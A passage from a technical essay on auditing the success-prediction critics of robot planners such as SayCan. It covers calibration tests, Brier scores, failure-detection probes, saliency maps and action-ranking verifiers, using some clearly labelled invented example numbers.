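When Ahn and colleagues tested their policies, they already did much of what a calibration test of the critic requires. They moved the objects to random positions before each attempt, added one or two distracting objects, and stopped the robot after 50 actions if it hadn't stopped by itself. If they had also saved the critic's score at the start of each attempt, the same trials would have tested its calibration.

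Here are invented results for 100 picks, with 20 at each of five scores:

| Affordance score | Successes out of 20 | Observed rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 3 | 15% | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 40% | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 55% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 70% | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 17 | 85% | 0.15 |

The critic ranks the groups correctly, but its scores are too extreme. Picks with low scores succeed more often than predicted, and picks with high scores succeed less often. Rescaling limits that are too close together would produce this pattern.

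The Brier score in the last column is the average squared difference between the prediction $f_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. In the second row, the eight successes contribute $(0.2-1)^2 = 0.64$ each and the twelve failures $0.2^2 = 0.04$ each, for an average of 0.28. The average over all 100 picks is 0.21.

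*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) splits this number into two parts. The first, about 0.02 here, measures calibration as the average squared gap between the score and the observed success rate. The builder can remove it by changing the scores to match the observed rates. The second, about 0.19, comes from groups in which some attempts succeed and others fail. Removing it requires a critic that can tell those attempts apart.

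The second part matters because calibration alone is easy to achieve. The robot succeeded in 53 of the 100 picks, so a critic that returned 0.53 for every pick would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Its Brier score would be about 0.25, a useful baseline for the 0.21 in the example.

With only 20 attempts per group, even the gap in the second row might just be luck, since a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 64% could plausibly produce 8 successes. Scores of exactly 0 and 1 are easier to refute, because one success shows that a pick scored 0 was possible and one failure shows that a pick scored 1 wasn't certain.

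The auditor should also split the results by object and location. If a critic gives cans and bags of chips 0.5 each, and the robot picks up 90% of the cans and 10% of the bags, the critic will look perfectly calibrated when the two are pooled in equal numbers. *FailBench* (2026) raises a similar concern about tests of failure detectors, which are models that judge whether a robot has failed. It reports that many benchmarks cover one robot performing one family of tasks under one definition of failure, so a good result may not carry over to another robot. *FailBench* instead compares thirteen detectors across several sources of data.

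Using a vision-language model in place of the human judges saves time but adds another set of errors. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, rating robot attempts from 1 to 5, gave a 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed and a 2 to one that opened it. *Robometer* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini marked many failed attempts as successes, while VLAC marked many successful attempts as failures. A judge like VLAC would make an accurate critic look too optimistic.

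### Calibration in recent robot models

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. These models usually have no critic, so researchers have looked for other ways to get an estimated chance of success from them.

The simplest way to estimate whether an attempt will succeed is to use the probabilities the model gives to the movements it selects. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this in simulation on 22 combinations of model and task suite, with 500 attempts for each suite. They say a meaningful study on real robots would have been prohibitively expensive. For the model OpenVLA, the estimates became more reliable until about halfway through an attempt, then stopped improving or got worse. One likely reason is that the model can still give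 its next movement a high probability after the robot has made a mistake, such as knocking over a bottle.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues point out that these probabilities can also mislead when the movement doesn't matter to the task. If demonstrators opened and closed an empty gripper at random, the model will be uncertain about that movement even though it has no effect on the task.

They compared such estimates with SAFE, a method from *SAFE* (2025) that trains a small network to predict failure from the robot model's internal activity. They also trained SAFE's network in a new way, by moving each prediction toward the prediction for the following moment, much as SayCan's value function learns. These are the Brier scores on tasks that the predictors hadn't seen in training:

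| Robot model and test | Average movement probability | SAFE | SAFE with the new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.364 | 0.255 | 0.218 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.282 | 0.213 | 0.153 |
| UniVLA, simulation | 0.532 | 0.162 | 0.100 |
| π0-FAST, simulation | 0.218 | 0.148 | 0.163 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.294 | 0.288 | 0.215 |

Always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, whatever the outcomes. The movement probabilities scored worse than that in four of the five tests, and SAFE scored worse in two. The new training brought every score below 0.25, though it made the predictions worse in one test.

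Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also prove that the predictor with the lowest expected Brier score is the value function of the policy that controls the robot. This supports SayCan's use of a value function as its critic, though its critic for picking belongs to a different policy from the one that moves the arm.

Many papers report AUROC, a ranking measure, instead of calibration. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a better score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One measure can improve while the other gets worse. For OpenVLA in simulation, the new training improved SAFE's Brier score on unseen tasks from 0.255 to 0.218 but lowered its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.65.

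A SayCan-style planner needs a critic that ranks picks correctly and also scores them on the right scale. If a critic halved every correct value, it would still rank the picks perfectly, but each pick would compete at half its proper score against skills such as "go to the table", whose scores are calculated from distance. The planner would then reject picks it should have chosen.

### Why rejected skills leave no evidence

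Suppose the robot succeeds in 70% of its attempts to pick up a bag of chips, but the critic gives that pick a score of 0.05. The robot succeeds with a particular can just 30% of the time, but the critic gives that pick 0.9. The planner keeps choosing the can, and after 20 attempts the log contains about 14 failures. The planner rarely chooses the bag, so the log contains almost no data about it. Using the log to improve the critic will therefore lower the can's score but leave the bag's score unchanged.

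A builder who repeatedly corrects the critic using the log of attempted skills will fix the scores that are too high but leave the ones that are too low. The success rate in the log then rises because the robot mostly attempts skills that work, but the critic's low scores may still rule out many others that would work.

Even the few low-scoring skills that the robot attempts are a biased sample. The planner chooses a pick with an affordance score of 0.1 only when the language model gives it a much higher probability than any other skill. Those situations may differ from the ones in which the planner rejected a pick with the same score. For example, the user may have just mentioned a sponge lying in front of the robot.

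Random trials solve this problem. In the paired audit described earlier, the robot follows the language model's first choice in a random tenth of overrides. But a calibration test should sample from all rejected skills that are safe to attempt, because a score can be far too low even for a skill the language model ranked third.

The auditor can then use the results to estimate how many of the rejected picks would have succeeded. Suppose the planner rejected 200 safe picks, and the robot attempted a random 20 of them and succeeded six times. The best estimate is that 60 of the 200 would have succeeded, although anything from about 24 to 108 is plausible. For skills too dangerous to attempt, the auditor has to report that the scores are untested.

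Scores that are too low are a practical concern when a vision-language model replaces the value function. *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies* (Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which received images and a short description of a robot and listed the objects it could push, cut, scoop up and so on. The models seldom listed impossible actions, but they often left out possible ones, especially unusual uses of a tool. Some omissions came from vocabulary. For a humanoid robot, for example, the models tended to name other human actions instead of "push".

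A planner that used these lists as affordance scores would make few attempts that were bound to fail, so its log would look excellent. Jones and colleagues consider this caution good for safety but warn that robots may underuse their abilities.

### What causes wrong values

The picking critic estimates the value of many possible movements and outputs the highest estimate. If the estimates contain random errors, the highest will usually be too high. Suppose every movement has a true value of 0.3, and the estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of ten independent estimates will average about 0.45, and the highest of 100 about 0.55. SayCan's rescaling would turn the true value of 0.3 into an affordance score of 0.33, 0.45 into 0.83, and 0.55 into 1. Similar movements probably have similar errors, so the real overestimate would be smaller.

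In a log, this overestimation appears as high-scoring picks that fail too often, and may also appear as scores that fall during the attempt. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) presents a reward model that, like SayCan's critic, estimates the probability of eventual success. The paper proves that the true probability at any moment equals the expected final result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. For picks that start at 0.8, the correct score may rise to 1 in some attempts and drop to 0 in others, but the average should stay at 0.8. If the average drops to 0.6 within a few seconds, the early scores or the later ones are wrong.

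This check needs no human judges, but a critic that always returns 0.5 would pass it. In SayCan, a falling average could also mean that the policy moving the arm is worse than the one whose success the critic learned to predict.

The auditor can also rerun the critic on a saved image and have it search through more movements. If the score rises, the search may have found a better movement or just one with a larger scoring error. The auditor can tell which by checking whether picks with the higher scores succeed more often.

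A network's output can be too high or too low when an image differs from anything in its training data. In the log, these errors tend to cluster around new objects, new rooms and rearranged furniture. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a way to flag such scenes without any examples of failure. The method measures how far the robot model's internal activity is from its activity on the training data, taking into account how widely that data is spread. It also checks whether the model's successive plans for the same movements agree. A SayCan-style planner could save a similar distance next to each affordance score. The auditor could then test the scores with large distances first, though a score for an unfamiliar scene may still be correct.

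SayCan's picking critic learned from simulated attempts, so it can be wrong because real images look different from simulated ones or because real objects behave differently. To separate these causes, the auditor can set up the same scene in the simulator and in the kitchen. If the critic gives the two images different scores, the problem is at least partly visual. If the scores match but the real robot fails more often, the problem is probably physical, such as a bag that is more slippery than its simulated version.

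Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan with the same critic in the mock kitchen where the robot's skills were trained and in a real office kitchen. The share of correct plans fell only from 84% to 81%, but the share of requests the robot completed fell from 74% to 60%. For instructions that spell out the steps, the share of correct plans stayed at 93%, while completion fell from 87% to 47%. If trouble picking up objects caused those failures and the critic gave the same scores in both kitchens, the scores were too high at least in the office kitchen. Ahn and colleagues don't publish the scores, and some of the failures may have come from driving or putting things down.

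A low affordance score can mean that a skill is impossible or that it is already done. Under the completed-skill rule described earlier, picking up a sponge that is already in the gripper can score as low as picking up one that is out of reach. Human raters also labeled both cases "infeasible" when they screened attempts for training SayCan's imitation policies.

The planner could make two errors about whether a pick is finished. If it misses a completed pick, the same skill may appear twice in a row in the log. If it wrongly treats a pick as finished, the log will show a high raw value, a low affordance score and an empty gripper. Two of the four embodiment failures in the FLAN version of the paper began with an object in the gripper, which would fit this kind of confusion. Confirming it would require the saved values and the state of the gripper at each step.

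### Reliable scores and the reasons for them

A calibration test can show that a score is reliable without showing which features of the scene produced it. Suppose the sponge lies beside the sink in every test scene that contains one. A critic that detects the sink but not the sponge would pass the test, then fail when the sponge was on the table.

The reverse is also possible. SayCan's rule for drawers is easy to explain, but its scores were poor predictions of success.

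If a robot stays in one kitchen, its builder may only need to know that the critic is reliable there. Before moving the robot to another kitchen, the builder also has to find out what the critic's scores depend on.

### Changing the scene and the wording

The most direct method is to change one thing at a time and record the score. For "pick up the sponge", an auditor could try these changes:

| Change | What a good critic's score should do |
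|---|---|
| Remove the sponge | Fall to the minimum |
| Move the sponge out of reach | Fall |
| Move it slightly, still within easy reach | Stay about the same |
| Dim the lights | Stay about the same, unless picks also fail more often |
| Put a coke can next to the sponge | Stay about the same, unless the can blocks the gripper |
| Change the label to "grab the sponge" | Stay about the same, unless the policy also does worse |

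Suppose the score is 0.80 with the sponge in place and 0.75 after the auditor removes it. The first score may have been accurate, but it depended little on the sponge. The auditor can then remove other objects until the score falls sharply.

The critic's search is partly random, so the auditor should first score the unchanged scene several times to see how much the score varies. The auditor should also record the raw value. Raw values of 0.05 and 0.19 both become an affordance score of 0, so a large response to a change in the scene could be missed if only the final score is recorded.

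This test needs only camera images, so it also works for skills that are too dangerous to attempt and for skills the planner always rejects. It can show that the critic gives a bag of chips the same low score whether or not the bag is there, but it can't show that a score of 0.3 should have been 0.7.

Ahn and colleagues randomly changed the brightness and contrast of SayCan's training images and shifted them slightly, so a large response from the critic to dim light or a small movement would be surprising. They also found that the critic learned less well from half-size images, which suggests that fine detail matters and that a smudged lens would be worth testing.

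Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, use the term "fat-hand" for an intervention that accidentally alters something else that matters. For example, moving the sponge to the edge of the counter also changes the light on it and the angle of the arm. Covering the sponge with a grey box in an image editor has a different drawback, because the critic has probably never seen a grey box floating over a counter. Removing the real sponge avoids this second problem.

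The effect of wording on a critic's scores needs a separate test. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) showed models recordings of real robots and asked them to rate each robot's progress from 1 to 5. For each recording, they changed only the description of the goal, for example from "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". The test had 2,390 recordings and 21,673 paraphrases, about nine per recording. Three language models checked the paraphrases for changes in meaning and, in a sample of 210, caught 24 of the 25 that people had flagged.

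The next table shows how often the same recording received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5). The first column covers paraphrases that replace words with synonyms, and the second covers paraphrases that switch between describing the action and describing the desired result.

| Model | Synonyms | Result instead of action |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 61% |
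| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 16% |
| RoboReward 4B | 3% | 9% |

RoboReward 4B, a small model trained to score robot recordings, was steadier than all the general models. But the recordings come from the same project as the model, so they may have been familiar to it. The gap also depends on the measure. Jeung and colleagues found that 4.5% of the harder paraphrases reversed RoboReward 4B's verdict on the original wording, compared with 4.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced the problem.

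In that test, the recording was finished, so a new description couldn't change what the robot had done. But an affordance score predicts a future attempt, and SayCan's picking policy also receives the skill's label. If the robot does worse when the label is "grab the sponge", a good critic should lower its score. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests for this by varying only the wording of a command, running the robot model several times with each version, and checking whether the model's uncertainty rises when its success rate falls.

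An auditor can do the same with a SayCan-style critic. The label that the language model scores should stay fixed during the test, so that any change in the plan comes from the critic.

Averaging over several wordings of an instruction can make the scores steadier. Zollo and Zemel averaged confidence over 20 rephrased instructions, while the robot still followed the original. For OpenVLA, this reduced the average gap between predicted and observed success by up to about 40%. The auditor should save the individual scores too, because an average of 0.5 could come from 20 scores near 0.5 or from ten zeros and ten ones.

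### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Researchers could make one for SayCan's critic by blurring small regions of the camera image or covering whole objects, one at a time, and recording how much the score changes. They could also calculate how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. If the map highlights the sponge, that alone doesn't show that the critic recognises the sponge or judges whether the robot can reach it.

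Atrey and colleagues examined how researchers used such maps to explain game-playing programs trained by reinforcement learning. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Of these, 40 used a map to explain the program's behaviour, but only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

They then tested three explanations themselves, using versions of two Atari games whose state they could change. This let them move an object within the game instead of blurring or covering pixels.

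The first explanation concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Programs often make a gap through the wall and send the ball behind it. The maps highlight this gap, which suggests that the program has learned to aim at gaps. If so, the maps should also highlight a gap elsewhere in the wall. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened on one side and strengthened on the other. Moving the ball and the paddle along with the gap didn't restore the pattern.

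In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score, as though the program relied on it. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it from time to time or replaced it with random numbers. The program's performance changed by different amounts, but the maps hardly changed. The correlation between changes in performance and changes in highlighting ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

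The third explanation was that the program focuses more on enemies when they are close. Over 1,000 frames, the highlighting showed no consistent relationship with distance. Moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect either.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but can't explain behaviour by themselves. They recommend turning each impression into a claim that an experiment could refute, then running the experiment.

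A defender of saliency maps can accept all three results and still find the maps useful. In Amidar, the program played worse when the score was scrambled, so the maps had correctly picked out something that affected it, though they didn't show how. In Breakout, the map may have been accurate and the human interpretation wrong, since the program may have learned about gaps in only one place. The experiments also covered only two games and one type of program. Atrey and colleagues note that explaining a series of actions is harder than explaining a judgement about a single image, which is what SayCan's critic makes.

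An auditor can use a map to decide quickly what to change first. If it highlights the sink, the next step is to put the sponge somewhere else.

### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a small model that predicts some fact from another network's activations, the numbers the network calculates between its input and its output. SAFE is a one- or two-layer probe that predicts failure from the last-layer activations of a vision-language-action model.

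In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) trained simpler probes on 500 simulated attempts by OpenVLA, 51.6% of which succeeded. The probes predicted the outcome of new attempts with an AUROC of 0.80. The result was almost the same, 0.81, when they first split the activations into 2,048 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation pattern using only a few features.

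A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for the robot to recover. Rogers and colleagues estimated when recovery became impossible by restarting the simulator from saved moments and letting the robot try again. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.71 with the features and 0.65 without them, and the margins of error overlapped. With a sensitive alarm threshold, the probe caught 88% of failures in time but also raised the alarm in 64% of successful attempts. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 14%, but the probe then caught only 33% of failures in time.

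These probes may partly have detected which task the robot was doing rather than whether the attempt was going wrong. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts to put a book in a caddy but only 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, so a probe that identified the moka pots could have predicted failure before the robot moved. Comparing the probes with a predictor that receives only the task's name would show how much they add beyond identifying the task.

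Individual features can suggest why an attempt failed. Of the 30 attempts that activated one feature most strongly, 29 failed, and the robot was often hovering almost motionless near an object. Rogers and colleagues used a vision-language model to describe 12 such features and tested whether the descriptions could identify new examples. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions assigned to the wrong features. One description, of an open gripper approaching a moka pot, scored only 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

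A probe of SayCan's critic could help separate "impossible" from "already done". The auditor would collect the critic's activations from scenes with the sponge in the gripper and scenes with no sponge, then train the probe to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the critic may not use it to calculate the score.

To find out whether the critic's score depends on the activations that the probe relies on, the auditor has to change those activations and see whether the score changes too. If the score stays the same, it probably depends on something else. Rogers and colleagues describe their own features only as candidate causes, but they cite other researchers who changed how a robot moved by altering individual features.

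## Finding the critic in other robot designs

Many robot programs can reject one component's first choice because of another component's score, even though nothing in the code is called an affordance score. An override needs at least two candidates and a rule for keeping one, so an auditor can start by looking for every place where the program generates several options and keeps only one, whether it sorts them, takes a maximum, draws at random or counts votes. The auditor can then find out what the program scores there, when it does so, and what a person sees afterwards.

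| Design | What the program scores | When | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan with an extra factor | Possible next steps | Before each step of the plan | A list of steps |
| Search over sequences | Series of steps | Before settling on the first step | The winning series |
| Ranking of movements | Small motor actions | Throughout the movement | The instruction, unchanged |
| Affordance inside one model | Parts of the image, or nothing | While computing the movement | A sentence or a highlighted region |

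SayCan's multiplication is now one of several designs and is not the standard. Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) note in *RoboMonkey* that vision-language-action models typically generate a single chunk of actions (a short run of movements) for each observation. With only one candidate, there is nothing to override unless a builder adds more candidates and a way to choose between them.

### A payoff score next to the feasibility score

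SayCan's formula has no term for the length of the plan. *SayCanPay* (Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt, 2024) adds a payoff score, which is higher for actions that lead to the goal sooner. The combined score is the product of the language, feasibility and payoff scores.

The opening example takes place in a simulated grid world, where the agent has to fetch a purple box from a locked room. A red key opens the door, but a green ball is in the way.

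| Next action | Language | Feasibility | Payoff | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick up green ball | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| pick up red key | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| toggle red door | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| done task | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The ball and the key tie on language and on feasibility, so the payoff score decides. Without it, the planner starts with the key, has to put it down again to move the ball, and needs nine steps instead of seven. (The four language scores add up to almost 4, so they can't be the probabilities of competing next steps. An auditor would want the raw ones.)

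The ratio test still works with three factors. Skill B beats skill A when the ratio of B's feasibility to A's, multiplied by the ratio of B's payoff to A's, exceeds the ratio of A's language score to B's. Setting each factor to 1 in turn shows which ones the decision depended on.

The feasibility score and the other added score both come from small text models, not from a robot's value function. The models receive the goal, a written description of the starting scene and the plan so far, but no camera image. Hazra and colleagues trained them on plans from a program that always finds a correct solution. The feasibility model learned to pick the program's next action from a batch that also contained actions from other steps of the same plan and from other plans.

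Some of those "wrong" actions were possible. For example, the agent can pick up the red key at the start, but if the expert moves the ball first, training can treat picking up the key as a wrong first step. A low feasibility score may therefore mean only that the expert would have done something else first. The model also receives the goal, so its score can change with the request even when the room stays the same, which SayCan's value function was designed to avoid.

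Hazra and colleagues compared three scoring rules with two language models, Vicuna and Flan-T5, on four simulated tasks. "Say" uses only the language score, "SayCan" adds feasibility, and "SayCanPay" adds both feasibility and estimated payoff. The numbers are successful plans out of 100, except for the new VirtualHome tasks, which are out of 20. At each step, the planner took the highest-scoring action without searching further ahead.

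| Task and model | Say | SayCan | SayCanPay | Say, new cases | SayCan, new cases | SayCanPay, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, Vicuna | 48 | 48 | 50 | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Tower of Hanoi, Flan-T5 | 30 | 39 | 42 | 22 | 18 | 16 |
| Blocks in bowls, Vicuna | 51 | 52 | 54 | 30 | 10 | 6 |
| Blocks in bowls, Flan-T5 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 94 | 26 | 18 |
| BabyAI grid world, Vicuna | 62 | 81 | 88 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
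| BabyAI grid world, Flan-T5 | 0 | 30 | 36 | 1 | 28 | 28 |
| VirtualHome chores, Vicuna | 32 | 49 | 52 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| VirtualHome chores, Flan-T5 | 0 | 30 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

On familiar kinds of cases, the added scores never hurt and often helped a lot. Results were mixed on the new cases, which had unseen colours, more objects or longer tasks. In the row for blocks in bowls with Flan-T5, the language model planned correctly 94 times on its own but only 26 times with the feasibility score added. The critic therefore turned at least 68 successes into failures, and adding the payoff score lowered the count further. Hazra and colleagues suspect that their learned models don't carry over to unfamiliar data in some environments.

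Another of their tests separates bad proposals from bad scoring. They replaced the language model with a perfect proposer, which offered the correct action and two distractors at every step. With SayCan scoring, the planner still failed 12 times out of 100 on the Tower of Hanoi, 30 on blocks, 10 in the grid world and 40 on household chores. Because the correct action was always on the list, the scoring must have ranked a distractor above it at some step in each failure.

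### When a later step rejects an earlier one

A planner can also score a series of skills together, as Text2Motion (Lin et al., 2023) does. A step that is easy on its own can then be rejected because of the steps that have to follow it.

Suppose a user wants a box moved under a low shelf. The robot can carry the box there or push it with a hook. These numbers are invented:

| Plan | Language score | First skill | Second skill | Combined score |
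|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the box, put it under the shelf | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.029 |
| pick up the hook, push the box under the shelf | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.144 |

If the language model's preference comes entirely from the first step, SayCan will compare 0.60 × 0.95 with 0.20 × 0.90 and pick up the box. The arm will then hit the shelf. Scoring both steps together favours the hook.

An auditor who checks only the first step won't understand the decision, because "pick up the box" has both the higher language score and the higher affordance score. The first plan lost because one of its other steps, which isn't in the printed plan, scored 0.05. Changing that score to 1 would raise the first plan to 0.57 and reverse the decision, whereas changing the 0.95 to 1 would not. The log therefore has to include the losing sequences, with a score for every step.

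To give the next skill its score of 0.05, the planner also has to predict the state the robot will be in once it is holding the box. If that prediction is wrong, even an accurate critic can reject a good plan, so the log should include the predicted states too.

SayCanPay's search mode gives some idea of how much keeping alternative plans matters. It uses beam search, as Grounded Decoding can, but keeps three partial plans instead of partial sentences. On the Tower of Hanoi with Vicuna, the planner succeeded 48 times with or without the feasibility score when it committed to one step at a time. With beam search, adding the feasibility score raised the number of successes from 54 to 68. A low score on a later step can rule out a plan that began badly, as long as the planner has kept another one. Part of the improvement comes from the search itself, which raised successes from 48 to 54 with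 the language score alone.

The published formula for this search is worth checking against the code, because its notation doesn't make clear whether the payoff score belongs inside the logarithms it sums or multiplies them from outside. Multiplying from outside would favour useless actions, since a payoff of zero would turn a negative logarithm into zero, the best possible value. The formula for the step-by-step version puts the payoff inside, which is presumably what Hazra and colleagues intended here too. The running total also includes payoff estimates from earlier steps, so it may need the same correction as beam search in Grounded Decoding.

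### Ranking movements under an unchanged instruction

SayCan uses a value function to rank commands. In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) use one to rank the movements that could carry out a single command. Others had tried this in simulation, but Nakamoto and colleagues describe their method, V-GPS, as the first to sample and rank actions for general-purpose policies on real robots.

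1. The robot's policy receives the camera image and the instruction, and generates several candidate movements.
2. A value function scores each candidate, given the same image and instruction.
3. The robot executes the highest-scoring one, or draws one at random with the odds tilted toward high scores.
4. The cycle repeats with a new image.

One test instruction was to put a mushroom on a cloth. The policy, Octo-small-1.5, could grasp the mushroom but tended to let go before it was over the cloth. The value function gave higher scores to keeping the gripper closed until the mushroom was in place, and the success rate rose from 35% to 70%. Over six real tasks, the average success rate rose from 24% to 44%.

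The instruction and all other readable text were the same with and without the critic, and they described the task correctly. But the critic influenced when the gripper opened, which often determined whether the mushroom landed on the cloth.

Nakamoto and colleagues found that training worked better with a reward of −1 at each time step before completion and 0 at the end than with 0 before completion and 1 at the end. These values are therefore closer to a penalty for the time still needed. A movement that scores −8 ranks above one that scores −12, but neither score is a chance of success, so neither can be compared with an affordance score of 0.7.

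The greedy version doesn't multiply anything either. The policy's probabilities determine which movements are likely to be on the list, and the critic's score alone determines which of those is chosen. If the policy gives a 5% probability to keeping the gripper closed, ten samples will include at least one such movement about 40% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). In the other 60%, the robot can't choose a closed gripper, however high the critic would have scored it. An auditor who finds the mushroom on the table needs to know whether the critic scored the right movement below another one or the policy never sampled it.

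The random version brings the product back in another form. As the number of samples grows, the probability of executing action $a$ approaches

$$P(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\beta}$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the action's probability under the policy, $Q(a)$ is its value and $\beta$ is a setting that controls how strongly the values count. This resembles SayCan's formula, with two differences. The robot draws an action instead of taking the best one, and the second factor can never be zero, so no veto is possible.

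Counting overrides works poorly here because ten random samples have no clear first choice. A critic that ranked them without regard to sampling order would pass over the first one nine times out of ten, usually for a movement that is almost the same. It is more useful to record the movement the policy alone would have made, measure how far the executed movement is from it, and flag every moment when the two differ on opening or closing the gripper.

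RoboMonkey, a system by Kwok and colleagues, adds steps between the policy and the critic. The policy, OpenVLA, generates a few candidate actions, and a majority vote among them decides whether the gripper opens or closes. The program then fits a bell curve to the candidates' positions and rotations and draws new actions from it, usually 16 in the timing tests. A seven-billion-parameter vision-language model, called the verifier, scores the new actions and picks one.

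As a result, the robot may execute a movement that OpenVLA never proposed. The verifier can't change the gripper action, because the vote has already fixed it. If the robot drops a mushroom too early, an engineer would check the value function or the list of samples in V-GPS, but the vote in RoboMonkey.

The verifier's score instead predicts how similar an action is to what a demonstrator would have done. Kwok and colleagues took recorded demonstrations, generated alternative actions for the same moments and, in each pair of actions, labelled the one numerically closer to the demonstrator's as better. They trained the verifier on 20 million such comparisons. The score may correlate with success, but an unusual movement that works equally well would get a low score.

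In 40 real-world trials, ten on each of four tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, the robot succeeded 24 times (60%) with RoboMonkey, 14 times (35%) with OpenVLA alone and 12 times (30%) with V-GPS added to OpenVLA. RoboMonkey's advantage over OpenVLA alone is probably real, but the difference between OpenVLA with and without V-GPS could easily be chance.

Nakamoto and colleagues report that V-GPS raised OpenVLA's average success rate from 5% to 7% on four simulated tabletop tasks, while Kwok and colleagues report that it made OpenVLA worse on the same tasks. But OpenVLA alone succeeded roughly 38% of the time in Kwok and colleagues' tests, so the starting points were hardly comparable. A critic that slightly improves a weak policy could well make a better one worse. The effect also varied by task in Nakamoto and colleagues' tests. With the policy Octo-small, V-GPS raised success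 at putting an eggplant in a basket from 49% to 84% but lowered success at putting a spoon on a towel from 52% to 46%.

Newer designs change what the critic compares. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) argues that RoboMonkey's verifier, which is trained on actions like the policy's own, reinforces the policy's biases and can only refine small deviations from a single behaviour. The verifier proposed in the paper scores entire chunks of actions, so the candidates can represent different strategies. This helps an auditor because each decision covers a longer stretch of movement and is easier to describe, for example as reaching around a cup instead of over it.

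*Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) removes the second network. It samples several action chunks, ranks them by a confidence measure, and reports results competitive with a simplified RoboMonkey. Such a robot has no separate critic model, but its program still uses a score to discard candidates.

Logs for these systems get long. RoboMonkey makes about 1.5 decisions a second, so a 20-second task produces about 30 decisions and 480 scores. If the log includes the camera image and the candidates at each decision, an auditor can rescore the candidates later. An auditor couldn't tell from the executed movements alone whether the system had a critic.

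### Affordances inside the model that moves the robot

Some recent vision-language-action models produce affordances themselves, as an intermediate step before producing a movement. Here, "affordance" means an object, a place to grip, a free spot or a path, rather than a chance of success.

In *CoA-VLA* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the model works out which object to handle and where it is, which part to grasp, where to put it, and which path avoids collisions. For the request "Pour the drink", the object might be the teapot, given with its position in the image. The model can express these items as sentences with coordinates or as marks drawn on camera images, and the component that generates movements receives both. To save time, the model leaves out items it doesn't need at that moment, such as the grasp point once the gripper holds the object, so a missing line in the log doesn't mean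 the robot found nothing to grasp.

The model returns one teapot rather than a scored ranking of drinks, so there is nothing to compare with a language score. If it rejects a bottle because the bottle is out of reach, that happens inside the network.

*Afford-VLA* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a region of the image instead of text. The model divides the camera image into 256 patches, scores each one as a place to interact, and averages the visual features of the top 16. It passes that average to the action head, which computes movements. The scores can be logged, but they only rank places within one image. The model always selects 16 patches, even when the sponge is missing, so the region can't show that a task is impossible.

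The action head also receives the full image and the instruction, which means that it could in principle ignore the region. Wang and colleagues trained several versions and tested them on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| No region | 95.4% |
| Region predicted, but the action head doesn't receive it | 95.9% |
| Region from an external model, passed to the action head | 96.5% |
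| Region predicted and passed on, but action training can't adjust it | 91.3% |
| Full design | 97.4% |

The second row is a reason for caution about relying on the picture, because that version also predicts a region that a person could view on a screen, but the region has no direct route to the movement. In the fourth row, performance falls below that of the model with no region, which suggests that a region can influence the action head. None of these tests changes the region while the robot is running. Moving the highlighted patches from the fork to the cup, with the image and instruction unchanged, would show much more directly whether the arm follows them.

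*AffordanceWAM* (You, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts future camera images, a numerical map of where to interact, and a heatmap that overlays this map on the images. The part that generates actions receives internal features for the images and the numerical map. The heatmap is the easiest output to read, but the design blocks it from the action part so that this part relies less on general appearance and more on the map.

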